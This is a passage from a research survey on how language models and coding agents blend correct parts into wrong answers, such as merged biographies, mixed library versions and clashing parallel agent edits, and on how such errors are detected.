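The last two columns show the merging most directly. Llama's biographies nearly always seemed to describe one person but combined facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually kept people separate. The correction also reversed the ranking of Llama and Tulu. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama copied sentences from the passages more faithfully, which FActScore rewards, while Tulu was better at telling people apart.

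The gap between the two scores measures blending only roughly. FActScore counts support from any Wikipedia page, so a true claim that appears only on a page about a person's employer, for example, passes FActScore but fails D-FActScore. D-FActScore also averages over claims, so a biography with one borrowed date among twenty claims still scores 95%. An automatic version of the score ranked the three models in the same order as the fact-checkers did, but its gap for Llama was only 9 points, compared with their 16.

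*TriQua* (2026) calls claim-by-claim checking the dominant approach for long texts, and *FactCorrector* (2026) still counts a claim as supported if at least one passage supports it. A merged biography passes under this rule because each of its claims has a supporting passage.

The same weakness affects texts about a single set of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, split summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell the events in the wrong order. In one example, the true story begins with Mike's violence, followed by a breakup and then Amy's outing with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence. Like blends, these stories are false texts made of true parts, but all the events come from one correct account.

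The researchers compared checkers by AUROC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen true text above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, as expected from a method that ignores order. Asking GPT-4o mini to judge the whole text did best, at 64.2%, so reading everything together helped only a little.

### Four kinds of incomplete answer

A biography can hide a merger because it seldom gives two values for the same thing. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, asked for one fact at a time. They generated 36,098 questions about names shared by several people, places or things, and supplied documents containing a different answer for each. One question asks in which state Judge Day was born, and the documents cover three judges. The researchers sorted answers into five types, four of them incomplete:

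| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete | Charles Bernard Day: Alabama; Edward William Day: Rhode Island; William Louis Day: Ohio |
| Partial | William Louis Day: Ohio; Charles Bernard Day: Alabama |
| Ambiguous | Ohio, without saying which judge |
| Merged | All three states, as if there were only one judge |
| No answer | The documents don't contain the information |

Lee and colleagues consider the merged type the most harmful, because it can mislead a reader. An ambiguous answer is at least true of somebody. Here is how often five models gave each type:

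| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 32% | 15% | 21% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 42% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 34% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 47% | 19% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 25% | 12% | 21% | 3% |

The merged share is about one in five for every model, although the share of complete answers ranges from 7% to 39%. A program assigned the types by matching words, and it agreed well with a human reader on 500 answers. However, its merged category also includes answers that name one person properly and then add a fact about someone else without naming them.

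Some merged answers contradict themselves. When asked when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, Llama 2 7B gave the years 1929 to 1930 "and again" 1829 to 1838. A careful reader would suspect that the answer combines two senators. Nothing looks wrong in the Hanley biography, because a birth in 1936 and a death in 1970 are plausible for one man.

### Evidence about the cause

These answers come from models that write one token at a time, so they can't result from choosing several tokens independently in the same step. For *AmbigDocs*, Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, so random sampling can't explain those merged answers either.

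Lack of knowledge is also unlikely to be the main cause. The models recovered 77 to 85% of the words in the correct answers when they received only one of the documents, but 39 to 63% when they received all the documents. They could mostly give each answer separately, as the three-part test for a blend requires.

A model that merges two people with the same name seems to represent them separately but fail to use that distinction when it writes. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined how models represent names internally. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together, but by the eighth they were clearly separate. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 to 0.87. However, the test measured how models read names and did not ask them to write an answer from several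 documents.

The instructions may also contribute. Chiang and Lee asked for a biography of "the person", and both worked examples in their prompt described a single individual, which encourages a model to write about one person. In *AmbigDocs*, two worked examples of complete answers reduced GPT-4's share of merged answers from 21% to 13%, but changed the share by less than 2 percentage points in the other four models.

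None of this shows that the models switched between modes in the way the theory describes. A model could also produce the same output by misreading five passages as facts about one man and then summarising them consistently. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the model, before it writes, how many people the passages describe.

### Newer models

The models in both studies are several generations old, and later tests have measured something slightly different. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) gave 1,000 *AmbigDocs* questions to Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini. It counted a response as correct if it contained every valid answer and no wrong one. By that rule, "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio" would be correct, so the scores don't measure how often the models merged different people into one.

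The closest recent measurement concerns *agents*, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a product search or a customer database. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied what agents say about the product, flight or account they finally choose. A phantom merge is a claim about the chosen item that the agent's own evidence on that item doesn't support, and that meets at least one of these conditions:

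- **Another item's fact:** the evidence supports the claim for a different item.
- **The user's wish:** the user asked for a feature, and the agent states that the item has it.
- **A contradiction:** the claim has neither of those origins and conflicts with what the agent saw about the item.

Only the first resembles a blend. The table covers 1,000 simulated customer-service tasks per domain. It gives the share of tasks with at least one phantom merge and, in brackets, the share of the phantom-merge claims that were another item's facts:

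| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% (26%) | 3.1% (69%) | 54.1% (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1% (0%) | 2.5% (4%) | 27.4% (100%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34.0% (0%) | 16.5% (4%) | 11.7% (0%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5% (0%) | 0.4% (0%) | 0.6% (63%) |

In the telecom tasks, Qwen3 attributed another item's facts to the chosen one more than half the time, while Gemma 4, the newest of the four models, almost never did. Qwen3 completed only 4% of these tasks correctly and Gemma 4 only 12%, so these figures come mostly from failed attempts. But Qwen3 also merged facts in 17% of the telecom tasks it completed correctly.

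In most phantom merges in a fourth domain, shopping, the model repeated the user's wishes as facts. FActScore separated bad claims from good ones there with an AUROC of 58.2%, only slightly better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues had chosen many of the shopping tasks because they contained phantom merges, so the shopping rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Some mergers could begin before the model writes anything. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined 418 tools that agents use to look up records. Among general-purpose tools that limit the number of results, about two in five did not indicate that more records existed. One tool in a common retail benchmark finds customers by name and postcode and returns only the first match. If two customers match, an agent that relies on this tool may open the wrong account with no indication that there was another match.

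### An error that later claims build on

Many false answers are internally consistent. For example, a model may give the wrong year for a treaty and then describe the politics of that year. If the later claims depend on the year, correcting it should remove them.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this with 200 questions about obscure facts. Three models answered each question: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. From the 600 answers, the researchers selected those that committed to a wrong fact and added at least one claim that built on it. This left 111 answers. They then did three things with each:

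1. They cut the answer at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one and let the model continue.
2. They did the same with a different wrong fact.
3. They asked the question again on its own, to see whether the model knew the answer.

Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, counted false or unsupported claims after the inserted fact. With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The continuations were about as long as before, so the models hadn't avoided errors by writing less.

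Correcting the fact, however, worked no better than replacing it with another falsehood. Among the 97 answers where the model continued both times, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models also answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked separately, so the early errors had not led them to contradict facts they could otherwise state correctly.

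Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers selected answers. They kept only those in which further claims followed a wrong fact, so nearly all the originals contained later errors, and almost any new continuation would look better. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have invented some of the original errors independently of the wrong fact and happened not to repeat them. A control could keep the original wrong fact and sample several new continuations. ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest model, also supplied 72 of the 111 answers. The obscurity of the questions matters too, because earlier research on facts that models did know found that they supported a wrong answer with claims they rejected when asked separately.

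### Is a blend just one kind of hallucination?

The two errors differ in ways that affect how someone would look for them:

| | Merged biography | False fact with claims built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the parts true? | Yes, each of somebody | No, at least the first is false |
| Do the parts agree with each other? | Not for any real person, though they may seem to | Usually |
| Does checking each part find the error? | No, unless every check uses the same person | Yes, if a source covers the fact |
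| Does fixing the first error repair the rest? | Untested, and it may be unclear which part is the error | In about half the answers, but a new false fact did as well |

In the Hanley biography in the last row, the birth year is wrong if the subject is the football figure, and the year of death is wrong if he is the swimmer. An editor would have to decide which man the text is about before correcting it, and then remove every claim about the other.

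One false merger can also make another more likely. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) had models decide whether a new record belonged to the same person or thing as a group of earlier ones. With four correct records in the group, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted a record of a particular outsider 30.8% of the time. When one of the four was already a record of that outsider, it did so 55.1% of the time. Preventing the first false merger would therefore prevent some later ones, much as catching a false fact early keeps it from spreading. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed invented figures along a chain of agents and found that a check at the first handover caught 75% of them, while they were still plain numbers that a program could compare with a reference. The same check would miss a blend, because each number would match a real record.

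A merged biography is a hallucination in the broad sense, since it is fluent and false. Researchers often divide hallucinations into those that contradict the source and those that the source can't confirm. A merged biography fits neither group if the source is the whole of Wikipedia and the checker takes one claim at a time. It contradicts the source only once the checker decides which person the biography describes. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar line by reserving "pure hallucination" for claims that have no identifiable source and don't conflict with the evidence. A binary search that mixes two conventions is also a blend, but it isn't a hallucination in the usual sense because it makes no statement about the world.

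A developer who assumes every false answer comes from missing knowledge will give the model more documents. That should help with the obscure questions in the substitution test, but in *AmbigDocs* the models already had the right documents. When Lee and colleagues added more search results, the models' scores for matching answers to the right names fell, GPT-4's from 0.47 to 0.36. A more direct precaution is to establish first whom or what the name refers to. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles an expert's published work for use by AI agents, checks whether a name is ambiguous before it gathers any sources. If it is, the tool either prompts the user to choose a person or stops.

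A Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, because it considered them Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and Google disputes the ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Forrester (2026, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*) counts two German courts that now take this view, and warns that confusing one person or company with another can turn true facts into a false answer. If courts judge the answer as a whole, a company may not be able to defend it by producing a source for every sentence.

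## Observation: code, plans and projects shared between agents

A model can merge code from two programming languages or two versions of a library, much as it can merge the biographies of two people with the same name. Errors are easier to detect in code than in biographies because running the code usually shows that something is wrong. But most studies of coding errors record only the symptom, such as a missing argument, and not whether the model combined two correct programs.

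### Programs in the wrong language

In *Programming Language Confusion*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2025) checked how often ten models wrote in the requested programming language. On problems covering 13 languages, the share of programs in the requested language ranged from 74% for StarCoder2 15B to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B. In one example, CodeLlama received the opening of a Java class and wrote a Python function.

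Most of these failures are complete switches to another language. The researchers labeled each program with one language and then tested whether it followed that language's grammar. Depending on the model, 93% to 99% of the programs in the wrong language passed. A program that is entirely valid Python is not a mixture of Python and Java, so any real mixtures would be among the few that failed.

Mixtures are more common in programming languages that were rare in a model's training data. *CangjieBench* (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a language with little public code. On average, about 59% of failed programs contained invalid syntax that resembled another language. Adding a grammar reference to the prompt cut this to 28–30%, while retrieving relevant code or documentation left it at 56–61%.

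These programs combine two languages but don't pass the three-part test for a blended answer. They fail the first condition because no correct Cangjie program contains the borrowed lines. The models also did better with the grammar reference, which suggests that they hadn't learned Cangjie well enough to write it correctly, and the third condition excludes that kind of error.

### Old and new versions

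A program can use an outdated version of a language throughout, or it can mix two versions. This short script does the second:

```python
name = "Ada"
print "Hello, " + name      # valid only in Python 2
print(f"Hello, {name}")     # valid only in Python 3
```

Neither Python 2 nor Python 3 will run the script. If the request left the version open, the script is a blended answer, because each line could appear in a correct program. If the request specified Python 3, the first `print` line is wrong. A program written entirely in Python 2 would also fail that request, but its lines would be consistent with each other.

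Benchmarks that specify a version can't detect blends in the strict sense, but they can show whether an old version interferes with a new one. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each require a particular version of a Python library. Most of the versions came out before the models' training ended, so their training data probably included both the old and the new usage. The strongest models of 2025 solved 48 to 51% of the problems on the first try. GPT-4.1's score rose from 49% to 63% when it was given the error from one visible test.

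The pass rate doesn't show how many of the failures came from mixing versions. In the published example, GPT-4o mini had to draw a plot with version 0.13.0 of the library Seaborn. It set the width with the argument `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Nothing else in the line is specific to the new version, so the model gave the old answer rather than a mixture. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same skill, similarly criticises an earlier one for combining version errors with other invented names in one score.

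In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 18 specialised languages, such as those for describing circuits or querying databases, and found models mixing versions of the same language. In OpenQASM 3, a language for quantum computers, programs could contain syntax from earlier versions alongside features of the new one. In SysML v2, which describes engineering systems, models often produced fragments that looked like version 1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model may have seen far more of the old version, and so falls back on it despite the instructions.

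The paper presents this as a qualitative observation and gives no count of the cases. The models also scored zero on the OpenQASM 3 tasks and close to zero on SysML v2, so there is no evidence that they could have written the new version correctly.

### The closest thing to a count

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a category for programs that use old and new functions together. The researchers collected 270 changes to Python libraries, all more recent than the training data of the 11 models they tested. Each prompt described a change, included the new documentation and asked for a working example. In the most successful setup, the models also reasoned before writing and checked their code afterwards.

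Under that setup, an automatic judge found 195 programs that had not adopted the change. It then sorted them by type of failure:

- **Omission:** 42% ignored the change.
- **Old function only:** 16% used just the function that the change was meant to replace.
- **Mixed:** 12% used both old and new patterns in the same program.

The remaining programs mostly used invented or irrelevant functions. The mixed group was about 24 of the 2,970 programs the models wrote, or 0.8%.

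That figure is probably too low. The 195 programs were supposed to include only those that made no attempt to use the new function, so most mixed programs should have been excluded. Another 781 programs attempted the change but failed to run, and Ashik and colleagues sorted those into categories that don't include mixing. A call to the new function with the old version's arguments would count as "wrong parameters", which made up 27% of these failures. On the other hand, the researchers did not run the 24 mixed programs, and some may work, since many libraries keep an old function for a while after introducing its replacement.

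Other error studies put possible blends into broader categories. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), on code that sets up cloud servers, classifies outdated components as factual errors. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) found 32 cases in which a model called the right function with the wrong parameters, and suggests, without having measured the cause, that the model may have mixed conventions from similar libraries. None of these taxonomies counts blended answers separately, so they don't show what share of faulty code is blended.

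### Methods that don't fit together

A *class* is a unit of code whose functions, called *methods*, work on shared data. A model writing a class has many chances to blend correct answers, because the methods must all use the same names and formats for that data. In *ClassEval-Pro*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked five models to complete 300 classes from outlines. In one resulting class, one method stored a session's identifier as `_session_id`, but another looked for `session_id`. Either name would have worked if every method had used it.

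That error came from an experiment that resembles parallel decoding. The models wrote each part of the class without seeing the others, and a program then assembled the parts. Here is how this compares with writing the whole class in one pass:

| Model | One pass: whole class correct | One pass: single methods correct | In isolation: whole class correct | In isolation: single methods correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
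| Qwen3 480B | 45.6% | 84.2% | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.1% | 83.0% | 21.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 80.5% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 40.5% | 78.2% | 7.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.9% | 61.3% | 17.7% | 40.1% |

Every model did worse when it wrote the parts in isolation, but the success rate for single methods fell too. Some methods may have failed because they relied on a name that was spelled differently in another part. Others may have contained their own errors because the model had less context. Gemini's score of 8% for single methods suggests a more basic problem than mismatched names.

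The gap in accuracy between single methods and whole classes doesn't by itself show a failure to coordinate methods, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret it. A class in the benchmark has about nine methods, and if each independently had an 84% chance of being correct, all nine would be correct only 21% of the time. Qwen3 480B did better than that, getting whole classes right 46% of the time when it wrote them in one pass.

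Their error analysis is more direct. Three annotators examined 500 failed classes in which at least some methods worked:

| Main cause | Share | Could it include blends? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 56.2% | Rarely |
| Broken dependency on a field, method or library | 38.0% | Yes, among other errors |
| Methods that are plausible alone but don't work together | 2.6% | Yes |
| Syntax errors | 0.6% | Rarely |
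| Other | 2.6% | Unclear |

The 38% includes errors other than blending, so it doesn't estimate how often blending occurs. In one case, the outline specified a method with two optional arguments, and the model added a third that callers had to supply. The outline allowed only one correct version, and the model departed from it. Writing in isolation also didn't raise the share of dependency errors, which made up 37% of the sampled failures, compared with 44% for classes written in one pass. This comparison is rough because the samples came from the best model for each way of writing.

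### Plans and reasoning by one model

A plan can fail in the same way as a class. Suppose a company is moving a customer database to a new server. It could stop accepting orders, copy everything and switch over. Or it could keep taking orders during the copy, then transfer the changes made in the meantime. A blended plan might keep taking orders during the copy, then switch over without transferring the changes. The company would lose orders, even though each step belongs to one of the two good plans.

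Evidence about such plans is indirect. The closest experiment is Li and colleagues' replay of search records, which found almost no switching. However, the two methods in that experiment diverge earlier than two plans for moving a database might.

Studies of software repair examine longer reasoning but group errors differently. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 real problem reports to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, with three attempts each. They examined 243 failed attempts by hand and assigned the errors to five stages of the work. Most errors occurred in choosing a strategy and working out its logic, often as partial fixes or destructive rewrites, and the fewest occurred in finding the faulty code.

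Sorting by stage doesn't isolate blends, because a repair that combines two incompatible strategies would fall into the same stage as one that follows a single bad strategy. To separate them, researchers could write two verified solutions to each problem, list each solution's assumptions, and record which assumption each step of the model's answer relies on. They would also have to show that the model can produce both solutions.

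### Two agents working on the same code

Independent choices are easier to study when two agents share a project, because the researcher controls what each agent can see. Developers usually give each agent its own copy of the code and combine the edits afterwards with Git, a program that tracks changes. Git reports a *merge conflict* if both agents changed the same lines. Otherwise, it combines the edits without checking whether the result works.

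*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents each had to add one feature, and the researchers had confirmed that the features could work together. The agents could message each other but couldn't see each other's code. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent adding both features.

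Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise success. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first message had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 51% for other pairs. Khatua and colleagues explain the lack of a significant rise in success by distinguishing where agents edit from what they write. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use. The edits merged without conflict, but the task failed.

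In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each agent had failed independently at the same rate, success would have fallen only to 57% with three and 47% with four. The steeper fall suggests that the agents' work clashed, although the sample is small.

### Requests that need the same line or the same format

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents that work for different people and may not know about each other. Their 155 tasks are of two kinds. In *contradictory* tasks, both requests require changes to the same code. For example, one person wants a list of names sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of descending order:

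```python
sorted(names, key=str.lower)                      # first agent
sorted(names, reverse=descending)                 # second agent
sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)  # satisfies both
```

The requests are compatible, as the third line shows, but neither agent's line satisfies both. In *complementary* tasks, the agents write different parts that have to fit together. One agent might write a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary.

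The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8. A pair succeeded if any of three ways of combining its edits worked, including one in which another model resolved the conflicts:

| Who did the work | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
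| Two agents at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% |
| One agent with both requests and the tests | 98% | 100% |
| Two unaware agents, each with the tests for its own request | 38% | Not tested |

The comparison with tests is the clearest evidence that the problem is coordination. A single agent with tests solved almost every contradictory task, so the tasks were within the model's ability. Two agents, each able to use tests to perfect its own part, succeeded together only 38% of the time.

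The result doesn't depend on one model. Across three open-weight models, each run in two agent programs, the average score on contradictory tasks fell from 60% for one agent to 19% for two unaware agents. It returned to 60% when the second agent started from the first one's finished code.

When Claude Opus 4.8 agents took turns, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of contradictory tasks. In those cases, the first request passed its tests only 37% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the history of edits increased overwriting, apparently because they treated the earlier changes as failed attempts at their own task.

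Mediratta and colleagues also examined every failed run of Claude Opus 4.8 in the single-agent and parallel conditions. When one agent had both requests, 92% of failures came from code that didn't do what the tests required. When two agents worked at once on contradictory tasks, 58% of failures involved two parts that each passed their own tests but couldn't be combined. Git reported a conflict in 98% of those cases, so a developer would notice the problem immediately.

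Failures on complementary tasks are less visible. In 53% of them, the edits merged without a conflict, but the parts used mismatched names, function arguments or data formats. These are the study's clearest candidates for blended answers. For example, a function that returns a list and a caller that expects a dictionary could each belong to a correct program.

### Why one benchmark found almost no clashes and nearly constant ones

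*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) measures how often code that works separately fails when combined, and its benchmark, STALE, gave two very different answers. The paper's example is a shop's price database. One agent speeds up the program by keeping recent prices in memory, and makes the existing update function delete the stored copy whenever it changes a price. Another agent, working from the old code, adds a function that updates many prices at once but doesn't delete the stored copies. Both edits work separately and merge without a conflict. If the new function then lowers a price from 100 to 80, the program can still show 100.

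Xia and colleagues count a clash, which they call *interference*, only if a test passes with each edit alone and fails with both. An early version of the grading produced many false alarms because it ran each edit alone on its own tests but ran the combined code on both sets. An edit that broke the other task's tests by itself therefore looked like a clash. Some agents had also altered the test files. After the researchers corrected both problems, nearly all the apparent clashes disappeared.

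They applied the measure to two kinds of task built on Django, a widely used web framework:

| | Pairs of past changes | Constructed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 417 pairs of changes that developers had accepted into Django | Scripted changes to 12 real Django functions |
| Runs | 834 | 108 |
| Runs with a clash | 1 (0.1%) | 105 (97%) |

The selection of tasks explains the difference better than the choice of model does. GPT-5.5, which produced the 97%, also had no clashes in 72 runs on the most closely linked pairs of past changes.

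Django's developers had already reviewed and accepted both changes in every past pair, so someone had probably made them compatible. The researchers then kept only pairs in which the developers' own edits combined without a conflict, which removed about 36% of one batch of candidates. The researchers found related changes by looking for edits to the same file, but two edits to a long file may be unrelated.

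The constructed tasks guarantee that the agent's code depends on something that has changed. A script renames a function, adds a required argument or changes the kind of value the function returns, while an agent that knows only the old version has to write code that uses it. If the old name no longer exists, code that calls it will fail however good the agent is. In a simpler set of artificial tasks with renamed functions or new required arguments, the number of failures exactly matched the number of changed functions.

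The 97% therefore applies to cases where one part relies on something the other has changed, which occurred at a rate of 0.1% among changes that had survived review. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure is an estimate for everyday work. Such an estimate would require records of what parallel agents wrote before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

A short message describing the other change prevented most of the constructed clashes. The agent succeeded in 89 of 108 runs (82%) when it received one. The researchers generated the message from the finished change, so it was complete and accurate. An agent halfway through its work could not describe its final code as reliably.

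A vague warning may not help at all. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026), one agent changed a field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that added up the amounts. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs without coordination, and in all 15 when the second agent learned only that someone might be editing the file. It succeeded in all 15 when a planning program told the second agent exactly what would change and combined the edits in the right order. Muku developed the planning program, and the experiment covers a single scenario, but the pattern matches the results from STALE.

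### How close is this to parallel decoding?

In some respects, the agents behave like a parallel decoder. One agent working alone can usually handle both requests, just as LLaDA 1.5 could shuffle a list when it wrote one token at a time. Letting one agent finish before the other starts recovers much of the loss, as does having a decoder fill in tokens one batch at a time. When the parts don't depend on each other, as in most of the past Django changes, working in parallel does little harm.

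But the agents also had less information than a parallel decoder does. A decoder conditions every token on the same prompt, while each agent normally saw only its own request. On contradictory tasks, giving both agents both requests raised success from 20% to 56%, close to the 62% for a single agent. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from each agent not knowing the other's request. The agents were also told to solve both problems together in this condition, which may account for part of the gain. A closer comparison with parallel decoding would give both agents both requests but no way to communicate.

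Many of the failures are not strictly blends of two correct answers either. In the sorting example, neither agent's line appears in the version that satisfies both requests. In the constructed Django tasks, the agent relied on outdated information when it called a function by its old name, and that call is wrong in any program where the name no longer exists.

Complementary tasks are the best match, and agents running on the same model have an advantage on them because they share habits. If each agent independently chooses the more common of two data formats 90% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). With five such choices, they will agree on all five only 37% of the time. Shared habits may help explain why unaware agents still completed 57% of complementary tasks, and pairs of different models might do worse.

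Agents can also repair their work in a way that most parallel decoders can't. In CooperBench and the study of shared codebases, the researchers graded the combined code without giving the agents a chance to fix it, so the success rates describe the first combined version. A development team would normally test the combined code and send failures back, and with good tests it could catch many of the clashes before release.

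## Tests of detection: finding a blend without knowing the right answer

Tests catch a faulty program only if someone knows what it should return. Similarly, the corrected fact score for shared names needs a page about each real person. Without such a reference, a detector can compare several answers to the same request or check one answer for parts that don't fit together. Researchers designed both kinds of detector to find errors in general, so their success rates don't directly show how many blends they would catch.

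### Running several programs on the same inputs

If two programs return different results for the same input, and only one result can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this observation into a measurement. Let $E$ be the chance that a program is wrong on a random input, and $I$ the chance that two independently sampled programs disagree on it. They can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong, so

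$$I \le E + E = 2E$$

The error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, which anyone can measure without knowing the right output.

The one-step decoder writes each of the eight binary searches equally often. When the eight programs search for 7 in [1, 3, 5, 7], six find it and two report that it is missing. The error rate on this input is 25%, and two random programs disagree with probability $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75$, or 37.5%. From the disagreement alone, an observer could conclude that at least 18.75% of the programs are wrong. But all eight programs find 5 in the same list, so comparing their outputs on that input would not show that any of them are faulty.

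Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They sampled ten programs per task and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. On average, disagreement among the programs revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors, and 69% of those in MBPP. The abstract describes this as finding two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the method flags tasks without identifying which programs are wrong.

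More samples help, with diminishing returns. These are the detection rates for GPT-4o:

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 also increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%, because the programs varied more. But agreement is weak evidence that a program is right. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error rate was 19%, compared with 30% for all tasks.

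### When every sample makes the same mistake

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) looked for tasks on which a model's answers agree with each other but are wrong. One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that contains both numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs returned the largest number every time, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest whole number. Comparing the programs with each other would not reveal the error.

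The researchers had three models write ten programs for each task. They then counted the tasks on which all ten programs behaved identically and failed the tests:

| Tasks | Range across models and task versions |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3% or more |
| MBPP | 10–16% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming competitions) | 18–32% |
| MBPP, rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory | 23–55% |

Unclear tasks led to more varied programs on average, but a model's programs often still shared one wrong reading of the task. A reading counted as wrong if it differed from the original task's intended meaning, so a program could follow a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request and still fail. The highest rates therefore partly reflect missing information in the task.

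Taking more samples removed only some of these cases. Sampling 25 programs instead of ten lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 11.1% to 8.5% on MBPP and from 32.4% to 26.4% on LiveCodeBench. If a different behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Some coding tools ask the user a question when a model's programs for the same task disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguous MBPP tasks, using another model as the user. The questions raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 51%, but the share of tasks on which the programs agreed on a wrong answer also rose, from 23% to 49%. The tool asked only about differences between the model's programs, so it could resolve a minor difference without correcting the main misunderstanding.

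The pattern also occurs outside programming. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) sampled 20 answers per question on multiple-choice benchmarks. When the most common answer was wrong, the wrong answers tended to concentrate on one option, especially in larger models and those trained to reason. In such cases, a majority vote among more samples would only select the same wrong answer.

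Comparing programs from different models helps, but their errors overlap too. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. In about two-thirds of the program pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. If one program fails five of 20 tests and another fails four, for example, chance would give one shared failure on average. Majority voting among five programs from a single model achieved 24% of the improvement possible if errors were independent, compared with 44% when the programs came from at least two models.

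Failures that look different can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these patterns came from one faulty shortcut, which used the overall size of a grid instead of the positions of its values. Counting patterns would greatly overstate the number of separate mistakes.

### Why disagreement is not blending

Two correct programs can disagree when a task allows more than one right output. Suppose the task is to return any position where the target occurs. In the list [5, 5], the closed binary search finds 5 at position 0 and the half-open one finds it at position 1. Both answers are right, but the comparison would count an error. Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms because they assume that each input has only one right output. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems that allowed more than one. The comparison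 would also fail for shuffling a list, one of the clearest cases of blending in parallel decoders, because two valid shuffles usually differ.

A model can also write the same blend every time. Suppose it produces one particular mixture with probability $q$ and a correct program otherwise, and the test inputs expose the difference. The chance that ten samples disagree is

$$1 - q^{10} - (1-q)^{10}$$

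This is 99.8% if half the programs are blends and 40% if either 5% or 95% are. It is zero if all of them are blends, so the method fails completely in the worst case.

Even when disagreement reveals an error, it doesn't show what kind. The programs that returned the largest number followed one reading of the task throughout, so they were not blends.

### What "incoherence" means in a study of longer reasoning

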